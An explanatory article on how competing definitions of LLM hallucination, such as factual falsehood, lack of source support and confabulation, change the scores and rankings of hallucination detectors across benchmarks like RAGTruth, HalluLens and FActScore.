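# How disagreements over what counts as a hallucination reshape detector rankings

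## How detectors are scored, and one answer judged four ways

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and the result can be fluent but wrong. Researchers call such output a hallucination, but the word has never had one settled meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that early language-processing researchers used it for text that was unfaithful to a source document, and that later authors extended it to false statements about the world, fabricated content and conflicts with instructions.

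A hallucination detector gives an output, or part of one, a score or verdict on whether it is hallucinated. Developers use detectors to hold back bad answers or to show readers which sentences to distrust. To compare detectors, researchers run them on a dataset whose answers are already labeled "hallucinated" or "clean", and rank them by how well their results match the labels. The labels therefore determine what counts as a mistake. Many datasets label factual correctness, which is whether a claim is true of the world, regardless of any supplied text. Many others label source faithfulness, which is whether a designated text supports the claim, such as the article behind a summary or a passage that a search system retrieved. A claim may be true yet absent from the retrieved text, or faithful to a text that is itself mistaken, as Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness-Aware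 Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. They consider scores from different benchmarks comparable only when the label definitions, units of text, measures and mix of examples are close enough.

### What goes in and what comes out

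A detector's fullest input is a triple of context, question and answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit built around that triple. Each of the toolkit's detectors returns a score between 0 and 1, a label, and optional evidence such as highlighted words or a written rationale. Many detectors take only part of the triple, and some never receive the context.

A detector's verdict can apply to a whole answer, a span of text or a single claim. Verdicts on spans or claims are easy to combine into one for the answer, usually by counting the answer as bad if it contains one bad claim, but a verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which claim caused it.

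### Five families and the evidence each one uses

**Entailment models.** A standard entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) use one in HallDetect, the detector they present in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. A language model first splits the answer into single claims. The system then divides the source document in five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks (at most 31 in total), and the entailment model compares every claim with every chunk. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability over all chunks minus its highest contradiction probability. If these are 0.95 and 0.05, the claim scores 0.90. A claim that the source never mentions gets two low probabilities and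 a score near 0. The system flags the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or below.

*MiniCheck* (2024) uses a simpler design that leaves out the contradiction class and sorts claims into supported and unsupported. The verdict also depends on the probability cut-off chosen, and *VeriTrail* (2025) tried five, from 0.5 to 0.9. A claim with an entailment probability of 0.65 is supported at a cut-off of 0.6 but unsupported at 0.7.

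An entailment model compares a claim only with the text it is given. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that their score indicates consistency with the source, not real-world truth. The same limit applies when the text is a short reference answer from a question-answering dataset. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that strict entailment cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one that the reference omits.

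**Claim-by-claim fact-checking with retrieval.** These systems also split an answer into claims, but then search for evidence. The usual example is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it as a language-model agent that breaks a long answer into individual facts, searches the web for each and judges whether the results support it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives a limit of five rounds of Google search per fact. A related system, VeriScore, extracts only the claims it classes as verifiable, so it may never judge an uncheckable remark.

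Fact-checkers and faithfulness checkers can use nearly the same method. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) ran one pipeline twice on ClimateGPT, a language model for climate questions, and changed only the evidence. The passages the model had received supported 30% of its claims, while a whole knowledge base of climate documents supported 61%. They regard the 61% as a lower bound because their search sometimes missed existing evidence. Other set-ups deliberately combine the two kinds of check. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* adds the source document to the web results and bases a single verdict on both.

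An **LLM judge** is a language model prompted to give the verdict. It can receive the source, a reference answer, search results or only the question and answer, and the prompt can state any definition of hallucination. What the model learned in training can also influence its verdict, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and telling judges to grade against the reference supplied. Half the answers matched the reference and half did not, so guessing would score 50%. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem may grow with newer models, but its argument about GPT-5.2 rests on how that model answers questions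 when text and memory conflict. Lee and colleagues measured grading itself, so their result is the better guide to judges. Even so, a designer who asks a judge to assess faithfulness should check that it is not assessing truth instead.

**Uncertainty-based detectors** use the generating model's token probabilities or the spread of its repeated answers. Perplexity, one of the simplest, is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it produced. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It is 0 if all ten samples mean the same thing, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if five mean one thing and five another. SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with fresh samples. One variant does this with an entailment model, which here tests self-consistency because its first text is another answer instead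 of a source.

A method that never receives the source cannot test faithfulness directly. An uncertainty-based detector picks up the source only indirectly, if at all, because a passage in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. This signal can mislead. Fadeeva and colleagues note that models become more confident in statements that appear in retrieved text, whether or not the statements are correct. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes confident errors as a weakness of all uncertainty-based detectors. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods and found that the detection methods among them flagged answers expressing uncertainty ("I am not sure, but...") more often than confident errors.

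A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted whether statements were true better than the probability of the word sequence did. A probe can use only what the activations encode, and the training labels determine which of that information an ordinary supervised probe relies on, so training on support labels teaches it something different from training on truth labels. The activations need not come from the model that wrote the answer. Parchiev and colleagues had no access to the models that generated the texts in one dataset, so they ran a different model over the texts and trained probes on its activations. They left uncertainty methods out of the comparison because they considered one model's uncertainty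 a poor substitute for another's.

### Four numbers

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random clean one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Papers often report it as a percentage. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, reports averages across question-answering datasets. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, these are 81.0 for a probe named SAPLMA, 76.0 for perplexity and 62.5 for semantic entropy.

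F1 does need a cut-off, because it judges flags and ignores the scores behind them. It combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that raises five flags, four of them right, on a dataset with eight hallucinated items has precision 0.8, recall 0.5 and F1 of about 0.62. F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. A useless detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.82 when 70% of items are hallucinated and 0.33 when 20% are, while its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Oukelmoun and colleagues concede that their own system, which flags readily, may look better for this reason on datasets with many hallucinations.

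The choice of metric can change which detector ranks first even when the labels stay the same. Parchiev and colleagues scored detectors on PsiloQA, a dataset that marks hallucinated text character by character. A probe had the highest AUROC, at 76.0, while a judge they had trained further on labelled examples scored 75.8. On F1 the judge led, 74.8 to 72.5. The 0.2-point gap in AUROC is tiny, but a leaderboard sorted by AUROC would still rank the probe first.

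Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items and each calls half of them hallucinated, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 10 items hallucinated, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 90 matches give a kappa of 0.44. Two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.808 on 300 answers. Researchers also compute kappa between an automatic labeller and a person, which matters when a language model supplied a dataset's labels.

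Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same detectors agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four detectors rank A, B, C, D on one dataset and B, A, C, D on another, five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so Kendall's version gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's version, which uses the differences in rank, gives 0.8.

### A misdated *Frankenstein*

An invented example shows the effect that labels alone can have. Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* was first published in 1818. Suppose a user gives a language model a passage that misdates the novel to 1820 and never names its author, and the model's answer makes four claims. Claim (a) repeats the wrong date. Claim (b) correctly names Shelley as the author, which the passage does not. Claim (c) is about a walk, and we assume that no surviving evidence confirms or contradicts it. Claim (d) cites a book that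 does not exist.

We label the claims under four definitions of hallucination and score two idealised detectors against each set of labels. An entailment checker flags the claims the passage doesn't support (b, c and d). A fact-checker with perfect knowledge of the record flags the false claims (a and d). A verdict is right when the detector flags a claim that the definition counts as a hallucination, or passes a claim that the definition allows.

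| | Falsehood | Lack of source support | Uncheckability | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The novel appeared in 1820 | marked | | | |
| (b) Mary Shelley wrote it | | marked | | |
| (c) She thought of its first line on a walk | | marked | marked | |
| (d) A book (which does not exist) discusses this | marked | marked | | marked |
| **Entailment checker: right verdicts** | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
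| **Fact-checker: right verdicts** | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The fact-checker leads under the falsehood and fabricated-citation definitions, and the entailment checker leads under the other two. Ranking by F1 gives the same leaders. Neither detector's verdicts change between columns. With only two detectors, the rank correlation between any two columns has to be 1 or −1, and it is −1 between falsehood and lack of source support.

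Claims (a) and (b) account for most of the difference between the detectors. An entailment checker passes the wrong date because the passage contains it, and flags the true authorship claim because the passage doesn't. A fact-checker flags the date and passes the authorship claim. Both detectors flag claim (d), so it doesn't affect how they compare.

The result depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how a fact-checker handles claim (c). Real systems often return three verdicts. To compare several of them on equal terms, *DeepFact* (2026) merges "inconclusive" with "contradictory" into one class of unsupported sentences. Under that rule, a fact-checker would flag claims (a), (c) and (d), and its row in the table would become 3, 2, 2 and 2. It would still lead under falsehood and lose under lack of source support, but it would tie in the last two columns.

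The unit being labeled also affects the scores. Under each of the four definitions, at least one claim in this answer is a hallucination. If the dataset labels whole answers, the answer therefore counts as hallucinated under all four, and both detectors are right each time because both flag it. The disagreement would return for an answer that contained only claim (b).

Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible mistakes, such as altered dates and people, into half of the retrieved passages in four question-answering datasets. They then tested which methods could detect factually wrong answers from a small Llama model. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when a method discards wrong answers first and near 0 when the order is random. AlignScore, a model that estimates how well a text supports a claim, scored −0.028. The probability that the Llama model assigned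 to the same answer without the passages scored 0.412. When the researchers mixed in irrelevant passages instead of corrupted ones, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.234 and 0.220. The study used one small model and deliberately added many errors, but it shows at scale the problem seen in claim (a), that support from a bad passage is not evidence that an answer is true.

The *Frankenstein* example shows that a reversal is possible, but it gives no reason to think reversals are common, because its four claims were chosen to make the definitions conflict. If we add 96 claims that are true, checkable and present in the passage, and both detectors get all of them right, the fact-checker leads by 100 to 97 under falsehood and trails by 97 to 100 under lack of source support. The order still flips, but a few wrong labels could erase the margin. How often it flips in practice depends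 on how many claims like (a) and (b) real datasets contain. Finding out requires scoring the same answers under different labels and, less cleanly, comparing the same detectors across different datasets.

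## Hallucination as a false claim about the world

Under the simplest definition, an output is hallucinated if it contains a false claim. To illustrate the danger of such claims, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3 that coughing can help stop a heart attack. A reader who believes this may be harmed, whether the model misread a document, absorbed a myth or guessed. Lin and colleagues also worry that unless people can be sure a model is truthful, they will avoid using it for medical or legal advice, even when it has the relevant knowledge.

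If a hallucination is a false claim about the world, a correct addition to the reference answer is not a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues imagine a question about the color of a clear sky, with "Blue" as the reference answer. If a model answers "blue" and adds that the shade is called cerulean, the addition is true, and a detector that flags the answer only withholds good information from the user. The definition also suits ordinary chatbot questions, which often have no source document for the answer to be faithful to.

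### The criterion written out

Valjakka and colleagues put the definition in a formula, which gives 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a clean one:

y_fact(a, R) = 1[ ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c)) ]

Here *a* is the answer and *R* is the set of reference answers. The value is 1 if the answer contains at least one claim *c* that the reference contradicts, or that is both specific and untrue. "Specific" covers dates, names, numbers, places and similar details.

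Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "Lyon" gets a 1 because it contradicts the reference. "Paris, founded in 1887" also gets a 1 because the date is specific and false, even though the main answer is correct. "I am not sure" gets a 0.

The formula's labels can differ from the truth in two ways. A vague false claim can avoid a 1 because the second condition applies only to specific claims. And if the reference is wrong, a true answer that contradicts it still gets a 1 under the first condition. The annotators read the reference first and turned to Wikipedia or a web search only when it didn't settle a claim. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this and define "true" as judged correct under their protocol.

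### How datasets decide what is false

The datasets that spread this definition differ in what they label and what they check it against. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Sets such as TriviaQA pair trivia questions with short reference answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks biographies fact by fact. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) has 35,000 samples, 30,000 of which ChatGPT wrote on request.

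| Dataset | Unit labeled | Evidence | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whole answer | True and false reference answers, with a supporting source | Its authors |
| Question-answering sets | Whole answer | Short reference answers | Usually a similarity rule or a language model |
| FActScore | Single fact | English Wikipedia | Paid freelancers |
| HaluEval, generated part | Answer, dialogue reply or summary | Material from an existing dataset | ChatGPT, by writing a wrong version on request |
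| HaluEval, user queries | Whole response, with bad spans marked | Web searches | Three people, by majority vote |

Lin and colleagues apply the strictest standard of truth, under which a claim must be literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, even though astrologers believe it. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, so a model could score perfectly on truthfulness by replying "No comment" to every question. They therefore score informativeness separately. An outside validator who chose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions disagreed with them on seven, though they suspect that some of those were the validator's mistakes.

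Question-answering datasets don't include labels for a model's answers, so each team testing a detector has to make its own. Many use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Valjakka and colleagues list detector papers that call an answer correct above a ROUGE-L of 0.3 and others that require 0.5. The same answer, scoring 0.4, would count as correct in the first group of papers and as a hallucination in the second.

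Min and colleagues broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Freelancers then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. Two freelancers worked independently on a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model. A model's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. It declined 14.2% of the prompts, and counting those as zeros would lower its score to 50.0%.

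Min and colleagues chose to judge each fact by whether a source that users trust supports it, rather than by a single global truth. They examined 30 facts labeled "not supported" from PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact. In another 7, the only evidence against the fact was that Wikipedia didn't mention it but should have if it were true, such as a film missing from an actor's page. Five were subjective remarks, and three were annotation errors. "Not supported" is therefore a rough stand-in for "false", even in biographies, which Min and colleagues chose because the facts in them are seldom debatable.

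HaluEval is further from a pure test of falsehood. For its generated part, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question and the right answer and told it to write a plausible wrong one, such as U.S. Highway 70 in place of U.S. Highway 60. One method they suggested was to make the answer too general or too specific, which can produce an answer that is unhelpful but true. For the 5,000 responses to user queries, the labelers counted false, unverifiable and irrelevant content as hallucination. They agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labelers) of 0.811. But Li and colleagues picked those queries because ChatGPT's answers to them varied most between samples, so the set probably contains few errors that ChatGPT repeats every time.

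These datasets are now mostly outdated as tests of new language models. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluLens* that models had seen TruthfulQA in training and that some of its reference answers were wrong. Under TruthfulQA's usual multiple-choice scoring, more than 200 of the answers marked wrong for one Llama model could have been right. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) offers 1,000 short factual questions from an earlier OpenAI set, with noisy and incorrect labels removed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds 2,104 human-checked questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. For longer text, *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore that keeps its assumptions, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact.

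Detector research has been slower to adopt newer datasets. Valjakka and colleagues (2026) drew their sample from three older ones, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used newer questions from HalluLens but combined them with a dataset from 2024.

### Confabulation: wrong answers that change

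Some researchers agree that a hallucination is a kind of error but want to reserve the word, or a replacement for it, for only some errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The term was still in use in 2026, when *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applied it to answers that contradict one another across samples.

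Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning and misconceptions learned from training data. They argue that these errors look alike but have different causes and need different remedies. This gives developers a good reason to separate them, but the distinction helps users less, because a repeated falsehood misleads them at least as much as a random one.

Farquhar and colleagues used the broader definition in their own experiment. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for a version that treats different wordings as different answers. They call this result a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the labels marked every incorrect answer, including the repeated errors that the method cannot detect.

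Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the main answer. They then tested how well detectors told each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
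|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy beats token probability on errors that vary but does slightly worse than chance on repeated errors. If the correct answers are the same in both tests, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the two columns. Token probability therefore overtakes semantic entropy once repeated errors make up more than about 27% of all errors. Tan and colleagues report seven other pairings of model and dataset. By the same calculation, another method that needs no training overtakes semantic entropy when repeated errors make up between 15% and 43% of all errors in six of these pairings, and 96% in the seventh.

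This is fairly direct evidence that a definition can reorder detectors, because the models and questions stay the same while the errors that count change. The gap may also grow with model size. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. The largest models they tested had about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

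The probe leads in both columns, but its score would fall under a strict confabulation label. That label doesn't count a repeated falsehood as a hallucination, so each one the probe correctly flagged as false would become a false positive. Semantic entropy's score would fall little, because it gives repeated errors about the same scores as correct answers.

### HalluLens: consistency with what the model was trained on

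Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose that after the 2024 Paris games, a model whose training ended in September 2023 says the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. They treat falsehoods learned from the training data the same way, because they don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of that data supports it.

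Their practical argument is that the two problems need different fixes. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but adds nothing to its knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply newer facts. The definition is very permissive, though. Web text supports many conspiracy theories, and a model that repeated one would not be hallucinating under it.

The HalluLens tests apply a different rule from the definition. For one of them, PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, and a second step produces a reference answer for each. An LLM judge then marks a model's answers as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and Bang and colleagues count the last two as hallucinations. An answer that repeats a common web myth contradicted by Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, although the definition exempts it. In practice, PreciseWikiQA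 labels whether answers are factually correct, on questions whose answers the model has probably seen.

The three views treat four typical cases as follows:

| | Factual correctness | Confabulation | HalluLens's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myth learned in training and always repeated | Hallucinated | Clean | Clean |
| Wrong guess that changes when asked again | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, unless some training text supports it |
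| Answer that has gone out of date | Hallucinated | Clean if always repeated | Clean |
| Refusal | Clean | Clean | Clean, but scored separately |

### What to do with refusals

None of these views counts a refusal as a hallucination, since it makes no false claim, so a model that refuses often can look better than it is. On PreciseWikiQA, Llama-3.1-405B gave wrong answers to 26.84% of the questions it attempted, against 45.15% for GPT-4o. But Llama refused 56.77% of the questions, while GPT-4o refused 4.13% and answered far more of the full set correctly. Bang and colleagues therefore report refusals beside the hallucination rate. They also ask about things that don't exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore, where they want the model to refuse.

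Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares how often five models name software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named, at 5.02%, and the lowest per response, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of prompts.

Refusals can distort rankings of detectors as well as rankings of models. Suppose a detector scores a random false answer above a random correct one 70% of the time, and above a random refusal 95% of the time. If the clean half of the dataset contains only correct answers, the detector's AUROC is 0.70. If half of the clean items are refusals, its AUROC rises to 0.825, even though the detector is no better at recognizing falsehoods. A detector that treats hesitation as a sign of error would have a lower AUROC with the refusals included. Agnimo and colleagues avoided the problem on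 PreciseWikiQA by dropping refusals before scoring.

### Which detectors should do well

If a hallucination is a false claim about the world, the detectors with the most evidence about the world should perform best. Fact-checkers that search for evidence fit this definition best, because they can accept true details that a short reference answer omits and catch falsehoods that the model repeats confidently. LLM judges should also benefit from evidence, and Li and colleagues found that supplying relevant knowledge helped them recognize hallucinated samples. An entailment model that sees only the reference answer should do badly, because it flags the omitted true details as well as false ones.

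A probe trained on truth labels may catch a falsehood the model learned in training. Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding a second probe that uses another model's activations. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently, so the second model often had information that the first lacked. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, the AUROC on repeated errors by a smaller Qwen model rose from 0.825 to 0.879.

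Uncertainty-based detectors should do well only where errors come with measurable uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 such methods on four datasets and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The datasets differ in task and length as well as in how they define hallucination, so the result doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the definition.

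### Truth changes, and somebody has to know it

The main objection is that judging factual correctness requires an oracle, a source that always gives the right verdict. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a formal theory that assumes one exists, in the form of a function that assigns a single correct output to every input. But some real questions don't have a single correct answer. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about which EU countries have big oil reserves, and the answer depends on what counts as big.

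The correct answer to even a clear question can change over time. TruthfulQA includes a question about where cannabis is legal in Asia, and its reference answer is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand decriminalized the drug after the dataset appeared and later reversed the change. In between, a model that described the law as it then stood would have contradicted the reference answer.

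Recording a date and a source with each label could solve much of this problem. The claim "illegal in every Asian country as of September 2021" doesn't become false when a law changes later. Dates don't settle disputed questions, such as whether there is strong evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development. For these, dataset builders can at best name the authority they rely on, as Min and colleagues do with Wikipedia, and accept its mistakes. In one of their examples, Wikipedia credits a filmmaker with several awards for a film that earned only one.

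HalluLens's definition needs an oracle too. It compares answers with the training data instead of the world, but outsiders can rarely search that data, so Bang and colleagues had to substitute Wikipedia. For a detector meant to protect users, the older definition is also more useful for judging outdated answers, because someone who asks about the latest Olympics wants to know if the answer is wrong today.

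Outdated labels are a more serious problem for rankings because they don't affect all detectors equally. A fact-checker that searches the live web will find the new answer and lose points for disagreeing with the old label, while a probe trained on equally old labels may gain points for agreeing with it. Unless someone updates the labels, a dataset can penalize the detectors that this definition should favor.

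## Hallucination as a claim the source does not support

People who ask for a summary of a document want to know what the document says, and so do many people who ask questions about retrieved text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a model an analysis of court rulings on medical marijuana and ask what the first circuit concluded. If the model adds a ruling from its training data, the user will mistake it for part of the analysis, even if the ruling is real.

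Under the source-faithfulness definition, an output is hallucinated if it contains a claim that the designated text doesn't support, so a checker needs no source of truth beyond that text. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that a summary can be checked without a separate correct answer, whereas open question answering requires one. For example, a checker can decide whether a summary matches a 2021 article without knowing whether cannabis is legal in Thailand today. The labels also don't go out of date, provided the dataset stores the article with the summary.

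### Misusing the source and adding to it

The definition fits the notation used earlier for false claims:

y_source(a, C) = 1[ ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : C ⊭ c ]

Here *C* is the designated text, and the value is 1 if the answer *a* contains at least one claim *c* that *C* doesn't establish, whether or not *c* is true. Belikova and Rykov describe both definitions in terms of whether a body of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. For faithfulness, the evidence is the supplied or retrieved text, and for factual correctness, it is the state of the world at a given time.

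This definition treats contradictions of the source and additions to it alike. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates them. Three annotators marked every unsupported span in five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, one written by a human and four by language models. An intrinsic error misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic error adds material that isn't in it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. A model that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error. A model that dated the election to 2016 made an extrinsic error, although the date was right.

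Later papers often define the two types more simply. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic error as one that cannot be verified from it. If the source describes an earthquake in 2020, changing the year to 2015 is intrinsic and mentioning a flood is extrinsic. The two sets of definitions can classify the same error differently. The Goldsmith article never rules out that Khan had once been mayor, so "former London mayor" is intrinsic under the 2020 definitions and extrinsic under the simpler ones. A detector's success rate on "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore depends partly on which definitions the annotators followed.

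### Four sets of rules

Datasets and leaderboards that use this definition still have to decide how to treat true claims that the source doesn't contain, common-sense inferences from the source, and mistakes copied from it.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses from six models. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from structured records and customer reviews, and summarized news. Annotators marked each hallucinated span with one of four labels:

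| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Plainly contradicts the source | The record says a restaurant takes no reservations, and the response says it does |
| Subtle conflict | Shifts the source's meaning | A ban on "disparaging" trademarks becomes a ban on "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | Adds a detail without any basis | The record lists takeout, and the response offers takeout and delivery |
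| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inferred detail or an assumption | A recipe says to stir in onions, and the response says "cooked onions" |

The onion example shows how strict the last label is. Maynez and colleagues don't count a detail as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, but Niu and colleagues include inferred details and common norms in their fourth category. Niu and colleagues gave LLM judges a looser definition, in which baseless information is neither substantiated by the source nor inferred from it. A judge that followed this definition could pass a span that the annotators had flagged.

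*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the dataset to test detectors and scores them on whole answers, so one flagged adjective can make a long answer count as a hallucination.

FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues' leaderboard, ranks language models rather than detectors, but it uses LLM judges to do so. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and instructs the model to use nothing else. A single ungrounded claim fails the whole response, though greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no support are exempt. Two of the three original judges used a prompt that allows world knowledge only when it is "truly trivial". In the prompt's example, the source gives the colors of apples and bananas, and the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues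 also forbid outside knowledge that conflicts with the document, so a model passes if it repeats an error in the document but fails if it silently corrects it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* kept these prompts in late 2025, updated the judges and tested factual correctness separately.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, ranks models by their summaries of more than 7,700 articles. It instructs the models: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The company's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The ban on inference applies to the models writing the summaries, but whether the ranking penalizes an inference depends on how HHEM was trained. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limits of existing detectors as the reason for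 adding FaithJudge, an LLM judge that draws on hallucinations marked by people.

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets in which people compared claims with documents. It has only two labels, supported and unsupported. Several of the original datasets had a middle category for partial support, and LLM-AggreFact labels those claims unsupported. A sentence with three supported facts and one true fact that is missing from the document therefore gets the same label as a sentence that contradicts the document.

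One of the ten datasets contains answers that models wrote after receiving randomly chosen documents. A correct sentence that a model wrote from memory counts as unsupported there, because the annotators compared it with the irrelevant documents. *MiniCheck* also explains why the benchmark leaves out FActScore, a set of biographies that people checked against Wikipedia. Those annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a retrieval system supplies, so a noticeable share of their labels look wrong when judged against the supplied text, even though they could still be right about the person's life.

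The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | True addition | Common-sense inference | Faithful copy of a source's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Hallucinated, with a flag that it may be true | Can count as subtle baseless information | Clean |
| FACTS Grounding | The whole response fails | Passes only if trivial | Clean |
| Vectara | Prompt forbids it, and HHEM's score decides | Prompt forbids it, and HHEM's score decides | Clean, if HHEM works as intended |
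| LLM-AggreFact | Unsupported | Depends on the annotators of the original dataset | Supported |

They agree on the last column and differ most on inference.

### Two sets of labels from one dataset

RAGTruth's released data flags additions that may be true as *implicit_true*. Niu and colleagues still count these spans as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly from outdated knowledge, and because developers of retrieval systems usually tell models not to state unsupported facts. They added the flag so that users with other needs could apply a different rule. It covers 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans (13.5%). The share is much higher in question answering (29%) than in business descriptions (10%) or news summaries (8%).

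A researcher can therefore score detectors twice on the same responses, once with strict labels that count every marked span and once with lenient labels that leave out the *implicit_true* spans. A response whose only marked spans are *implicit_true* is clean under the lenient labels. The 5,934 question-answering responses contain 846 of these spans, so at most about 14% of the responses could change label.

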